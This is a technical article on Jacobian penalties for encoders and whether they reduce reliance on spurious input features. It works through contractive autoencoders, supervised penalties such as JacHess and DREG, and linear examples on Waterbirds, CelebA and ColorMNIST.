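# Jacobian penalties on encoders and reliance on spurious input features

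## What the Jacobian of an encoder measures, and what makes a direction spurious

A Jacobian penalty is a term added to a neural network's training loss to make its internal representation less sensitive to small changes in the input. The term grows with the magnitude of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that measure how fast each internal feature changes as each input value changes. Researchers have long used such penalties to help networks generalise and withstand noise. More recent work uses them to reduce reliance on spurious features, which are properties of the training data, such as the background of a photograph, that predict the label during training but predict it differently or not at all once the model is in use. Whether the penalty helps depends on which input changes it makes the representation less sensitive to, and the Jacobian alone is not enough to identify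 which of those changes are harmful.

### Encoder, head and Jacobian

A network that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds can be split into an encoder and a head. Its input, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, is a list x of 150,528 numbers. The encoder, written φ, turns x into a shorter list, the representation. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the representation has 2,048 entries, called features. The head turns the representation into a prediction, usually with a single linear layer that gives one score per class.

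The input Jacobian J of the encoder has one row for each feature and one column for each input value. Entry (j, i) is the derivative of feature j with respect to input value i. Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020) use this definition in a survey that covers the contractive autoencoder, a network trained with a penalty on this matrix. For the bird classifier, J has about 308 million entries, so practical methods estimate its magnitude without computing the whole matrix. J also varies between photographs because the encoder is nonlinear.

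Patterns of pixel changes, such as a faint blue tint over the whole background, are usually of more interest than single pixels. Such a pattern can be written as a direction u of length one in input space. The length of Ju is then the distance the representation moves per unit of a small step along u. The singular value decomposition of J gives a set of perpendicular input directions, each with a singular value s. A small step along one of these directions moves the representation by s times the length of the step.

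The usual summary of all this is the squared Frobenius norm:

‖J‖²_F = sum of all squared entries of J = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The two sums agree because both equal the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of JᵀJ, a matrix whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values. The squared norm is therefore a total over directions and does not measure how that total is divided among them. For example, if the input had only two coordinates, the first for the background and the second for the shape of the bird, the output of an encoder with J = diag(3, 0.1) would move thirty times as far for a change of background as for an equal change of shape. An encoder with J = diag(0.1, 3) would do the reverse, but both have a squared norm of 9.01.

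### How far noise moves the representation

Add a small random vector δ to the input, with mean zero and covariance matrix S. To first order the representation moves by Jδ, and the squared length of that movement is

‖Jδ‖² = δᵀJᵀJδ = trace(J δδᵀ Jᵀ).

The average of δδᵀ is S, so the expected squared movement, or drift, is

E‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖² ≈ trace(J S Jᵀ).

If the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction and no correlation between directions, then S = σ²I and the right-hand side becomes σ²‖J‖²_F. So a developer who wants to shrink the Frobenius norm can compare the representation with and without noise instead of computing derivatives.

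With J = diag(3, 0.1) again and σ = 0.1, the drift is 0.01 × (9 + 0.01) = 0.0901, of which 0.09, or 99.9%, comes from the first direction. If noise of the same variance were added only along the second direction, the same encoder would have a drift of 0.0001, about 900 times smaller. Any drift figure should therefore be reported with the noise that produced it. The choice of S matters to the design of a penalty for the same reason, since putting more variance on some directions penalizes the encoder more for sensitivity along them. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) uses the same trace on a latent vector (the compressed code that an autoencoder produces), with noise whose size varies across latent dimensions.

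The identity is an approximation for small noise. For example, the one-dimensional encoder φ(x) = x² has derivative 2x, so the identity gives a drift of 4x²σ² under Gaussian noise, while the exact drift is 4x²σ² + 3σ⁴. At x = 1, the omitted 3σ⁴ is under one per cent of the approximate drift when σ = 0.1, but 75 per cent when σ = 1. At x = 0, the identity gives zero drift, while the exact drift is 3σ⁴. *The Matching Principle* (Rajput, 2026), a single-author preprint, proves more generally that if the Jacobian changes at a bounded rate across inputs, the error shrinks at least as fast as σ³, and at least as fast as σ⁴ when the noise is symmetric and the encoder is smooth enough.

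Drift in the representation matters because the representation is the head's input. If the head's output can move at most L times as far as its input, the mean squared movement of the output is at most L² times the drift, as Rajput notes. Low drift therefore guarantees stable predictions for a given L, but high drift is not necessarily harmful, since the head may put no weight on the features that move.

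*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) links this sort of penalty to input noise. It considers a network trained to minimise squared error on noisy inputs with unchanged targets, and expands the error in powers of the noise. The expansion, which Bishop credits to earlier work by Webb, adds to the ordinary error a term in the network's squared first derivatives and another in its second derivatives. Bishop showed that the second-derivative term can be dropped, because it multiplies the gap between the network's output and the average target, and at the minimum that gap is of the order of the noise variance. This leaves a penalty on squared first derivatives, which *Noise & Pattern* (Bauer and Müller, 2025) restates as σ² times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian.

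Bishop's result concerns the whole network's error against its targets, whereas the drift identity above involves no targets and applies to any layer. The two have the same leading term when applied to the same map, but Bishop's result about training error does not automatically extend to the network's internal representations.

### Core and spurious features

A core feature has the same relation to the label at deployment as in training. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data, but at deployment it predicts the label differently or not at all. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach low training error by classifying the landscape, which is a spurious feature, instead of the animal's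 shape, which is the core feature. Such a network can then fail on a cow at the beach.

They also give a numerical example. A core variable X₁ causes the label Y, with noise of variance σ² in both X₁ and Y, and Y causes a spurious variable X₂, with noise of variance 1. Least squares on both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). With σ² = 10, the weights are 0.09 for X₁ and 0.91 for X₂; with σ² = 20, they are 0.05 and 0.95. Regression on X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both cases. If X₂ has no connection to Y at deployment, the predictor that relies mostly on X₂ fails badly, even though it was fitted correctly.

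A spurious direction is the direction in which the input moves when only the spurious feature changes. For example, if the pond behind a duck is replaced with a forest and the duck's pixels stay the same, the difference between the two images, scaled to length one, is a spurious direction at that photograph. A different forest or a different duck gives a slightly different direction, so for natural images a family of spurious directions is more realistic than a single one.

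The Jacobian J alone does not show whether a direction is spurious; that takes knowledge from outside the network. J depends on the encoder and the image, while spuriousness depends on how features and labels are related in two populations, one of which the developer may not have seen. A large response along some direction could equally come from the encoder's use of a relevant feature, such as beak shape.

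### Input changes and correlation changes at deployment

Models meet two rather different kinds of trouble in use, and the literature on Jacobian penalties does not always keep them apart.

In a label-preserving change, the input moves while its label stays fixed. For example, a laboratory might stain its tissue slides a little darker, which should not alter a diagnosis, or a sensor might become noisier, which should not alter the activity it records. Each input actually moves by a displacement Δ, so the average outer product E[ΔΔᵀ] can replace S in the identity above. For small displacements, the trace then estimates the model's drift under the change. Rajput's theorems cover this setting but not changes in spurious correlations.

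A correlation change alters how often features and labels occur together, while individual images look much as they did before. For example, ducks on land, which were rare in training, become common. The change doesn't turn one image into another, so there is no displacement to average. The errors occur because the head learned to predict labels from the background.

A Jacobian penalty can still help in this case. If a duck's representation stays the same when its background changes, the share of ducks on land makes no difference to the head. But swapping the whole background is a much larger change than adding small noise, and small derivatives at the training images do not guarantee a small response to it. For example, let b be −1 for a pond and +1 for a forest, and let the encoder compute tanh(10b). The derivative is below one ten-millionth at both kinds of training image, yet the two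 representations lie almost 2 apart, the full range of the function, because the output changes almost entirely between ponds and forests, where there are no training images. A penalty measured only at the training images would be almost zero for this encoder. Evidence that a penalty lowers sensitivity to noise is therefore weak evidence that it lowers reliance on backgrounds.

Some applications have both problems. Pal and colleagues point out that medical datasets often pool images from institutions with different acquisition protocols. If one hospital also treats sicker patients, the look of its images predicts disease in training, and both the look and the prediction change at a new hospital.

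### Direct influence and screening in the training data

It also matters why the spurious feature predicts the label in training. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (Rajput, 2026), another single-author preprint, distinguishes between the reasons using the conditional mutual information I(n; y | s), where s is the core feature, n is the spurious one and y is the label. This is the amount of information n adds about y when s is already known.

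- **Direct influence**, I(n; y | s) > 0: a quarter of the labels in a digit dataset are wrong, and the colour of each digit follows the recorded label, so colour gives information about the errors that shape cannot.
- **Screening**, I(n; y | s) = 0: the digit fixes the label without error, and colour merely tends to go with certain digits, so colour adds nothing for someone who can read the digit.

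Both examples exist as variants of ColorMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits (also called Colored MNIST or CMNIST). The original version has direct influence. *Fishr* (2021) describes the task as telling digits 0–4 from digits 5–9, with 25% of labels flipped. Colour agrees with the label for 90% of images in one half of the training data, 80% in the other half, and 10% in the test data. A predictor that uses only shape scores 75% in both training and test, while one that uses only colour scores 85% in training and 10% at test.

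Even with access to both features, the most accurate predictor on the training data follows colour whenever shape and colour disagree, because the odds in favour of colour are 5.7 to 1 and the odds in favour of shape are only 3 to 1. It too scores 85% and then 10%. A penalty that removes the use of colour here must lower training accuracy by ten points, so a developer who tunes the penalty on data with the training correlations will conclude that it is harmful.

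*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes a screened variant of ColorMNIST, in which the digit alone determines the label and colour correlates with the label only because of how the images were selected. An ideal classifier doesn't need colour here, so a penalty could in principle remove its influence without reducing accuracy. Actual networks may still use colour because, as Pal and colleagues observe, they tend to learn simple cues before harder ones. A result on "ColorMNIST" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

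Rajput's example of direct influence is a linear model in which the label is a weighted sum of s and n plus noise, where the spurious feature n has coefficient ρ. Leaving n out of a predictor increases its squared error by at least ρ², regardless of the amount of training data. He also describes a chest X-ray classifier whose training data link scanner artefacts to diagnoses. He rightly treats direct influence in this case as a hypothesis until someone establishes that the artefact adds information beyond the pathology. This is hard to establish on real images because no dataset fully records the core feature.

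### Test sets and worst-group accuracy

Besides ColorMNIST, three image datasets recur in this literature. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water or land backgrounds, with 95% of the training birds on the matching background. CelebA contains celebrity portraits. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Camelyon17 contains small patches of lymph-node slides from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumour tissue in slides from a hospital absent from training.

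The first three test a change in correlation. Camelyon17 comes closer to testing a label-preserving change, since its hospitals differ in staining and equipment, although their patients may differ too.

Waterbirds and CelebA each divide into four groups, one for every combination of label and spurious feature. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists their sizes:

| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
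|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
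| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

In CelebA, men make up 48% of the non-blond training images but under 6% of the blond ones, so the correlation between gender and hair color mainly causes problems for one group, blond men.

Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the lowest-scoring group, reveals failures that average accuracy hides. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 to minimise only the average task loss. It reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. When they penalised the size of the network's weights much more strongly, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 95.7% and worst-group accuracy to 21.3%. A regulariser that restrains the whole network can therefore increase reliance on the background, which is a reason not to assume that a penalty on the whole Jacobian will reduce it.

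Worst-group accuracy is imprecise when the worst group is small. In CelebA that group is usually the blond men, who have 180 test images, so an accuracy near 41% has a margin of about seven points either way from sampling alone. Worst-group accuracy also doesn't show how a model would perform if the make-up of a group changed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that PDE, a competing method, had slightly better worst-group accuracy on the original data but dropped by about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group shifted.

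## Penalising every direction equally

A uniform penalty adds λ‖J‖²_F to the training loss, which penalises sensitivity equally in every input direction. Trained encoders still end up far more sensitive in some directions than in others, because sensitivity in some directions does more to reduce the rest of the loss. In an autoencoder, these are the directions that help reconstruct the input, and in a classifier, they are the ones that help predict the label. Neither objective separates core features from spurious ones, though for different reasons.

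### The contractive autoencoder

An autoencoder pairs an encoder f with a decoder g, and training adjusts both, without labels, until g(f(x)) is close to x. Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, added a Jacobian penalty on the encoder and minimised

sum over training inputs x of [ L(x, g(f(x))) + λ‖J(x)‖²_F ],

where L is the reconstruction error and λ is the penalty strength. Their encoder is a single layer of sigmoid units. Unit j computes a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights W_ji, and squashes it to a value h_j between 0 and 1. The decoder reuses the same weights, transposed.

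The slope of a sigmoid at output h is h(1 − h), so entry (j, i) of the Jacobian is h_j(1 − h_j)W_ji. Squaring the entries and adding them up gives

‖J‖²_F = Σ_j (h_j(1 − h_j))² Σ_i W_ji².

For one layer this costs about as much to compute as the reconstruction error.

Training can lower this sum by shrinking the weights or by pushing units towards the flat ends of the sigmoid. A unit whose squared weights add up to 4 contributes 0.25² × 4 = 0.25 to the penalty at h = 0.5, but only 0.0475² × 4, or about 0.009, at h = 0.95, which is 28 times less. Such saturation was common in practice. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, an average of 86% of the contractive autoencoder's units were below 0.05 or above 0.95 for a given image, compared with 50% for a plain autoencoder. For a linear encoder, which has no flat ends, the penalty is identical to weight decay, the ordinary penalty on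 squared weights.

If the penalty were the only loss, the encoder could reduce it to zero by giving every input the same representation. The reconstruction loss prevents this, since no decoder can recover different images from identical codes. Because the encoder and decoder share weights, the encoder also cannot lower the penalty by scaling everything down and leaving the decoder to scale it back up.

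Denoising autoencoders, which learn to recover a clean input from a noisy copy, implicitly apply nearly the same penalty. Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011) show this in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction* for squared error and small Gaussian noise, with a derivation much like Bishop's. But their result penalises the Jacobian of g(f(x)), the encoder and decoder combined, so a flat decoder can keep the penalty small while the encoder stays sensitive. This is a reason to prefer the contractive version when only the encoder will be kept.

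### Error rates and Jacobian norms

Rifai and colleagues trained a layer of 1,000 units without labels, used it to initialise a classifier, and then fine-tuned the whole classifier with labels. They compared several ways of training the layer without labels on MNIST and on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They measured the Jacobian norm before fine-tuning.

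| Unlabelled training method | MNIST test error | MNIST norm (×10⁻⁴) | CIFAR test error | CIFAR norm (×10⁻⁵) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Contractive autoencoder | 1.14% | 0.73 | 47.86% | 2.40 |
| Denoising, Gaussian noise | 1.18% | 0.86 | 54.81% | 4.94 |
| Denoising, masked pixels | 1.57% | 7.87 | 49.03% | 4.85 |
| Autoencoder with weight decay | 1.68% | 5.00 | 55.03% | 34.9 |
| Plain autoencoder | 1.78% | 17.5 | 55.47% | 44.9 |

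The contractive autoencoder has the lowest error and the lowest norm on both datasets, but the two quantities are less strongly correlated than Rifai and colleagues say. The two denoising methods have almost the same norm on CIFAR, yet their errors differ by nearly six points. On MNIST, the contractive autoencoder misclassifies four fewer images in 10,000 than Gaussian denoising does. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the norms in the table do not describe the classifiers that produced the errors.

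A second set of experiments compared two stacked contractive layers with three-layer networks from earlier work. The contractive network's error on plain digits was 2.48%, against 2.84% for the best earlier network. With a random photograph behind each digit, its error was 15.50%, slightly better than the earlier best of 16.31%. With random noise behind each digit, its error was 10.90%, much worse than the 6.73% of a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of generative network, although a penalty on sensitivity to small input changes might have been expected to help with noise. Both kinds of background were random with respect to the digit, so they were nuisances rather than spurious features, and none of the experiments measured reliance on a spurious feature.

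### The objection that a smaller norm leads to worse optima

Yu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Reconstruction of Hidden Representation for Robust Feature Extraction*, argue that minimising the Jacobian norm can lead to a much worse local optimum. They propose training the network to reconstruct its own hidden representation instead. In their first example, h = 2x₁ + 2x₂, both derivatives are constant, so the squared norm is 8 everywhere and gives a search for a lower norm no direction to follow. In their second, h = 40x₁ + e^(−x₂), the norm falls as x₂ grows but does not depend on x₁, so the search can drift any distance along x₁. They generalise the second example in a theorem that if one derivative is constant, some point has a lower norm but lies much farther from the optimum.

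The search in the proof varies the input x, whereas training keeps the inputs fixed and varies the weights. If the first function is written as h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the squared norm of its Jacobian is w₁² + w₂², which gradient descent can reduce by shrinking the weights. The theorem also leaves out the reconstruction error, which keeps a contractive autoencoder from collapsing. It therefore doesn't show that training with the penalty leads to worse optima.

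Another inequality in the same paper somewhat supports the penalty. As the reconstruction approaches the input, the error in reconstructing the hidden representation is at most the input's reconstruction error times ‖J‖²_F. A contractive autoencoder that keeps both factors small therefore also limits the hidden representation's reconstruction error, which Yu and colleagues want to minimise.

Their experiments give hidden reconstruction some support. On twelve small tabular datasets, with two hidden layers for each method, it had a lower error than the contractive autoencoder every time, although the reported ranges overlap on all twelve. Their image comparisons are harder to interpret because they compare networks of three or four layers with a two-layer contractive autoencoder. On MNIST, their three-layer network had an error of 1.12% with Gaussian noise and 1.35% with masking noise, while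 a one-layer contractive autoencoder had 1.14%. Hidden reconstruction may well be the better way to pre-train a network, but these results don't show that a low Jacobian norm does harm.

### Directions along the data and off it

The more serious limit of contraction concerns which input changes it makes the encoder less sensitive to. Rifai and colleagues describe the training images as lying near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. Moving along the surface turns one plausible image into another, for example by shifting or rotating an object. Moving off it produces changes rarely or never seen in the data, such as independent speckle on every pixel. If the encoder ignored a change along the surface, neighbouring training images would get the same code and the decoder could not reconstruct their differences. The need to reconstruct the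 images therefore keeps the encoder sensitive to changes along the surface, while the penalty can reduce its sensitivity to all others.

A linear autoencoder makes the contest explicit. Suppose that the features of the input vary independently around zero, that a given feature has variance v, and that the encoder multiplies it by w. The decoder multiplies by w again, so the feature's expected reconstruction error plus its penalty is

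v(1 − w²)² + λw².

The minimum is at w² = 1 − λ/(2v) if v is greater than λ/2, and at w = 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.2, a background of variance 1 gets w² = 0.9, an animal's shape of variance 0.25 gets w² = 0.6, and sensor noise of variance 0.01 gets w² = 0. The calculation uses each feature's variance but not the label, so the encoder discards the noise and keeps the background more faithfully than the shape.

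Real encoders are similarly sensitive in a few directions and flat in many others. Rifai and colleagues averaged the singular values of J over held-out greyscale CIFAR images. The contractive autoencoder had fewer large singular values than the other methods, and its values fell off more steeply. The denoising autoencoder came second, and the plain and weight-decayed autoencoders did not show this pattern. A follow-up paper, *Higher Order Contractive Auto-Encoder*, also describes a representation that varies most along the data manifold.

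A contractive encoder trained without labels will therefore tend to keep information about a background or colour that varies in the training data. Ponds and forests differ in thousands of pixels, so reconstruction error would be large if the encoding did not distinguish them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their own autoencoder may learn "inessential features such as backgrounds" even after it has eliminated noise. Contraction is more promising against changes that are absent from the training data. If every slide in a training set has the same stain, for example, the encoder may become insensitive to a slightly darker one.

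A very strong correlation between bird and background would not help the penalty reduce reliance on the background. If waterbirds always appeared on water and landbirds always on land, changing the background alone would produce an image unlike any in the training set, but the direction of that change would still lie partly along the data. Suppose bird and background each have one coordinate and always change together by equal amounts, so that the data vary along (1, 1)/√2. An encoder that responds only along that line still responds to a background-only change at 1/√2, or 71%, of its full rate. It responds to a bird-only change at the same rate, so removing its response to directions off the data does not make it favour the bird over the background.

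The flatness is also local. Rifai and colleagues sampled random points at increasing distances from held-out images and measured the ratio of the distance between the two codes to the distance between the two inputs. For the contractive autoencoder, this ratio rose until the inputs were roughly as far apart as the two most distant training examples, then fell as the encoder saturated. Replacing an image's background can therefore move the code farther than the Jacobian at that image predicts.

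Further contraction without labels can remove some of the protected directions. Rifai et al. (2012), in *A Generative Process for Contractive Auto-Encoders*, trained a second layer to be invariant to local directions of variation that the first layer had kept, and report that this can improve classification. That step doesn't use labels either, so nothing in it favours removing a background over removing a beak.

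### A test with self-supervised encoders

The argument so far depends on reconstruction, but many newer encoders learn without it. A joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to predict the representation of the next frame of a video from the representation of the current one. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) examines what such encoders retain from 17-frame sequences in which a single dot moves over a noisy background. The noise either changed at every frame or stayed fixed within a sequence and differed only between sequences. After training the encoders on a million sequences, the researchers fitted a linear layer to recover the dot's position from the representation.

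The JEPA encoders worked well with changing noise but failed with fixed noise, even after separate tuning for each noise level. An encoder can satisfy their training objective by encoding only the fixed background, because consecutive frames then have the same code and the prediction error is zero. The codes still differ between sequences, which satisfies the extra loss terms that stop all inputs from getting the same representation. The dot's position could still be recovered from an encoder trained by reconstruction when the noise was up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

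This supports the claim that training without labels can preserve a background, which in this case displaced the object of interest entirely. It also narrows the claim, because changing noise varies in the data just as fixed noise does, yet it did not displace the dot, since it is useless for predicting the next frame. What an unlabelled encoder keeps depends on its objective, and variation in the data is enough to preserve a feature only when the objective is reconstruction. The experiment used toy images and no Jacobian penalty, so how contraction would have changed the outcome is unknown. A uniform penalty would have penalised sensitivity to the background and the dot equally.

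### Replacing reconstruction with the task loss

In supervised training the loss becomes the task loss plus λ‖J‖²_F. The task loss no longer stops the penalty from removing sensitivity to random backgrounds, because the classifier can ignore them without losing accuracy. It still partly preserves sensitivity to a spurious background, which by definition predicts the training labels. If the background carries information that the core feature lacks, ignoring it raises the task loss. If it doesn't, the classifier could rely on the core feature instead, but a uniform penalty favours whichever predictive feature moves the input farther, and that may be the background. There is some reason for concern, because Sagawa and colleagues found that much stronger weight decay, the linear counterpart of the penalty, lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

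Supervised penalties are older than the contractive autoencoder. Drucker and LeCun introduced double backpropagation in 1992 to improve generalisation. Martnishn (2026), in the single-author preprint *DREG*, describes it as a similar penalty on the full network that requires significant computation. It is called "double" because the loss contains a derivative, which training has to differentiate again. Hoffman and colleagues (2019) reduced the computation by estimating the Jacobian norm of the logits, the class scores before they become probabilities. Martnishn credits their method with better robustness to adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes chosen to cause errors. These changes preserve the label, so resistance to them is little evidence about reliance on spurious features.

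#### JacHess

Language models read tokens, which cannot change by a small amount. Jukić and Šnajder (2025), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, therefore take derivatives with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. Their method, JacHess, penalises the Jacobian norm of the representation at every layer. It also penalises the norms of Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives, for a random sample of features. In its stronger variant, training alternates between fine-tuning on labelled text and regularisation alone on 1,000 unlabelled examples.

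On eight tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, this variant raised the average score of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) from 86.8 to 89.5 and that of the much smaller OPT-125M from 69.4 to 73.9. Jukić and Šnajder then fine-tuned models on one dataset and tested them on another with the same kind of task. The table also includes results for a penalty on the logits alone, following Hoffman and colleagues. Scores are accuracies, except for the paraphrase pairs, which are scored by F1, which combines precision and recall.

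| Fine-tuned on → tested on | OPT-6.7B: no penalty | Logit penalty | JacHess | Llama 2: no penalty | Logit penalty | JacHess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IMDb → SST-2 (sentiment) | 83.2 | 86.5 | 87.9 | 89.2 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| SST-2 → IMDb (sentiment) | 78.9 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 82.4 | 83.2 | 83.8 |
| RTE → QNLI (inference) | 74.2 | 77.2 | 79.5 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 79.6 |
| QNLI → RTE (inference) | 79.4 | 80.4 | 81.5 | 83.2 | 84.2 | 85.2 |
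| MRPC → QQP (paraphrase) | 69.3 | 70.7 | 72.9 | 74.1 | 76.1 | 78.7 |
| QQP → MRPC (paraphrase) | 76.4 | 77.2 | 81.0 | 79.0 | 79.9 | 86.1 |

JacHess improved every pair, by an average of 3.6 points for OPT-6.7B and 3.4 for Llama 2. The logit penalty also improved every pair, but by only 1.7 and 1.1 points. Part of JacHess's gain is general improvement unrelated to the shift. On the five GLUE datasets in the table, it gained an average of 2.3 and 2.4 points even when models were tested on the dataset they had trained on, which leaves roughly one point that might be specific to the change of domain.

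It is also doubtful that the Jacobian term contributes much of this. When Jukić and Šnajder reduced the number of features in the Hessian term to zero, Llama 2's average GLUE score was 87.3, half a point higher than with no penalty. The 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model scored half a point lower than with no penalty. Most of the benefit seems to come from penalising curvature, which a penalty on J does not do.

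None of these experiments isolates a spurious feature. Film reviews and question pairs differ between datasets in vocabulary, length and subject, and any of these might also relate differently to the label. A paraphrase model might, for example, rely on the number of shared words, but Jukić and Šnajder did not sort test examples by such a cue, so a higher score on a new domain could come from less reliance on it or from better use of other features.

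#### DREG

Martnishn applies the contractive formula to each layer of a classifier. Each layer's penalty is the sum over its units of φ′(z)² times the sum of the unit's squared weights, where φ is the activation function and z is the unit's input before activation. The total penalty is the average over layers. With one sigmoid layer, this equals the penalty of Rifai and colleagues. In a deeper network, it limits each layer's response to the layer below and controls the response to the original input only indirectly.

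The experiment compared DREG with four other regularisers and with no regularisation. It used eight datasets, four activation functions and five random seeds, for a total of 960 training runs. The networks were small, with two or three hidden layers, and λ was fixed at 10⁻²·⁵. DREG had the highest average accuracy, 76.70%, compared with 76.27% without regularisation. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reached 76.55%, which was not statistically significantly different from DREG.

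Martnishn also reports a smaller drop from "clean" to "messy" data, 2.41 points against 2.97 without regularisation. But the clean and messy averages cover different datasets, so the drop partly reflects how hard each dataset is. Results on single datasets are more informative. On heartbeat recordings with heavy Gaussian noise, DREG's lead over the average of the alternatives was 0.07 points, although input noise is what a Jacobian penalty should handle best. Its largest lead, 1.29 points, came on MNIST with 40% of the training labels corrupted.

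Martnishn warns against extending these results to domain shift, and none of the datasets contained a controlled spurious feature. The gain under label noise does not carry over to the original ColorMNIST, where a network can use colour to fit many of the wrong labels. Martnishn's MNIST has no such cue, so a network can fit the wrong labels only by memorising individual images, which a smoothness penalty makes harder.

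## Checking the size of the spurious feature before using a uniform penalty

A uniform penalty treats sensitivity in every input direction equally. But the less a feature moves the input, the larger the derivative the encoder needs to extract the same information, and the penalty grows with the square of that derivative. The penalty's effect on a feature therefore depends on the feature's amplitude, which is the distance the input moves, in the input's units, when the feature changes by one standard deviation. A spurious feature's amplitude can be large or small, so a uniform penalty can lower reliance on it, leave it unchanged or raise it. Even a linear predictor with squared loss can show all three outcomes.

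### A spurious feature that adds information

Let s be the core feature and n the spurious one, independent of each other, each with mean zero and variance one. The label is y = s + 0.5n, so this is a case of direct influence. The predictor receives the input (s, bn), in which s has amplitude 1 and n has amplitude b, and it outputs w₁s + w₂bn. Its Jacobian is the row (w₁, w₂), so the uniform penalty is λ(w₁² + w₂²) and the whole problem is ridge regression. The expected loss is

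(1 − w₁)² + (0.5 − bw₂)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²),

and setting its derivatives to zero gives

w₁ = 1/(1 + λ) and bw₂ = 0.5 × b²/(b² + λ).

These two quantities measure reliance, since they are the changes in the prediction when s or n changes by one standard deviation. The penalty multiplies the reliance on a feature of amplitude a by a²/(a² + λ), which is close to one for large amplitudes and close to zero for small ones. With λ = 1 the results are:

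| Amplitude of n | Reliance on s | Reliance on n | Ratio of n to s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any, without a penalty | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

The label depends on n in the same way in every row. Only the units of the input differ, as when someone records a length in centimetres instead of metres.

At b = 3, the penalty lowers the reliance on n from 0.50 to 0.45. A developer who measured only the sensitivity to n would count this as progress, although the reliance on s has halved. In a classifier that predicts a class from the sign of the score, only the ratio of the reliance on n to the reliance on s matters, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no decision. Strengthening the penalty raises this ratio, which is 2.6 at λ = 10 and approaches 0.5b², or 4.5, as λ grows.

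### A spurious feature that adds nothing

A uniform penalty can create reliance on n even when s screens n off from the label. Suppose y = s, n has a correlation of 0.9 with s, and b is still 3. Without a penalty, the best predictor is s itself, which has zero error and ignores n. With λ = 1, the reliance on s falls to 0.21 and the reliance on n rises from zero to 0.64. The coordinate 3n has nine times the variance of s, so a small weight on it reproduces much of the label at a low penalty.

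This looks harmless in training because n usually moves with s, so the prediction rises on average by 0.21 + 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.79 for each unit of s. If the correlation reverses to −0.9 at deployment, the same sum gives −0.36, and the prediction tends to fall when the label rises. The mean squared error increases from 0.12 to 1.93, about twice the error of always predicting zero. The uniform penalty has made the model rely on the spurious feature, which the unpenalised optimum does not do.

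Equal amplitudes do not entirely fix this. With b = 1, the reliance is 0.37 on s and 0.28 on n. The two features mostly rise and fall together, so the input's variance is 1.9 along the direction in which they agree and 0.1 along the direction in which they differ. A predictor needs the second direction to tell s from n, but the penalty leaves only 9% of the predictor's response along it, compared with 66% along the first.

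### Adversarial training has the same bias

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found a closely related effect in adversarial training. This method changes each training input, within a fixed budget ε, in whatever way most increases the loss, and then trains the network on the changed input. They analyse a linear model with Gaussian inputs in which the label depends only on the core features. If θ is the vector of weights and σ_θ² is the model's mean squared error on unchanged inputs, the adversarial loss equals

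c₂σ_θ² + (c₁σ_θ + ε‖θ‖_q)²,

where c₁ = √(2/π), about 0.80, and c₂ = 1 − c₁². Adversarial training thus adds a penalty on the weights, and the way the budget is measured determines which norm of the weights it penalises:

| What the budget limits | What the penalty measures | Reliance on spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1) | Largest weight | Rises with the budget |
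| Length of the change (ℓ2) | Length of θ | Rises with the budget |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | Sum of the absolute weights | Rises only if the spurious features have a larger scale |

The last column comes from calculations with two core and three spurious features. Moayeri and colleagues explain the pattern as a game between the attacker and the model. An attacker with a fixed total budget can do less to each feature if the model uses more features, so spreading weight onto the spurious ones helps the model. An ℓ∞ attacker can use the full budget on every feature at once, so spreading the weight doesn't help unless the spurious features are too large for the budget to disturb. Under ℓ1 training with a large budget, the share of squared weight on spurious features levels off at their share of all features, which is 60% if six features out of ten are spurious.

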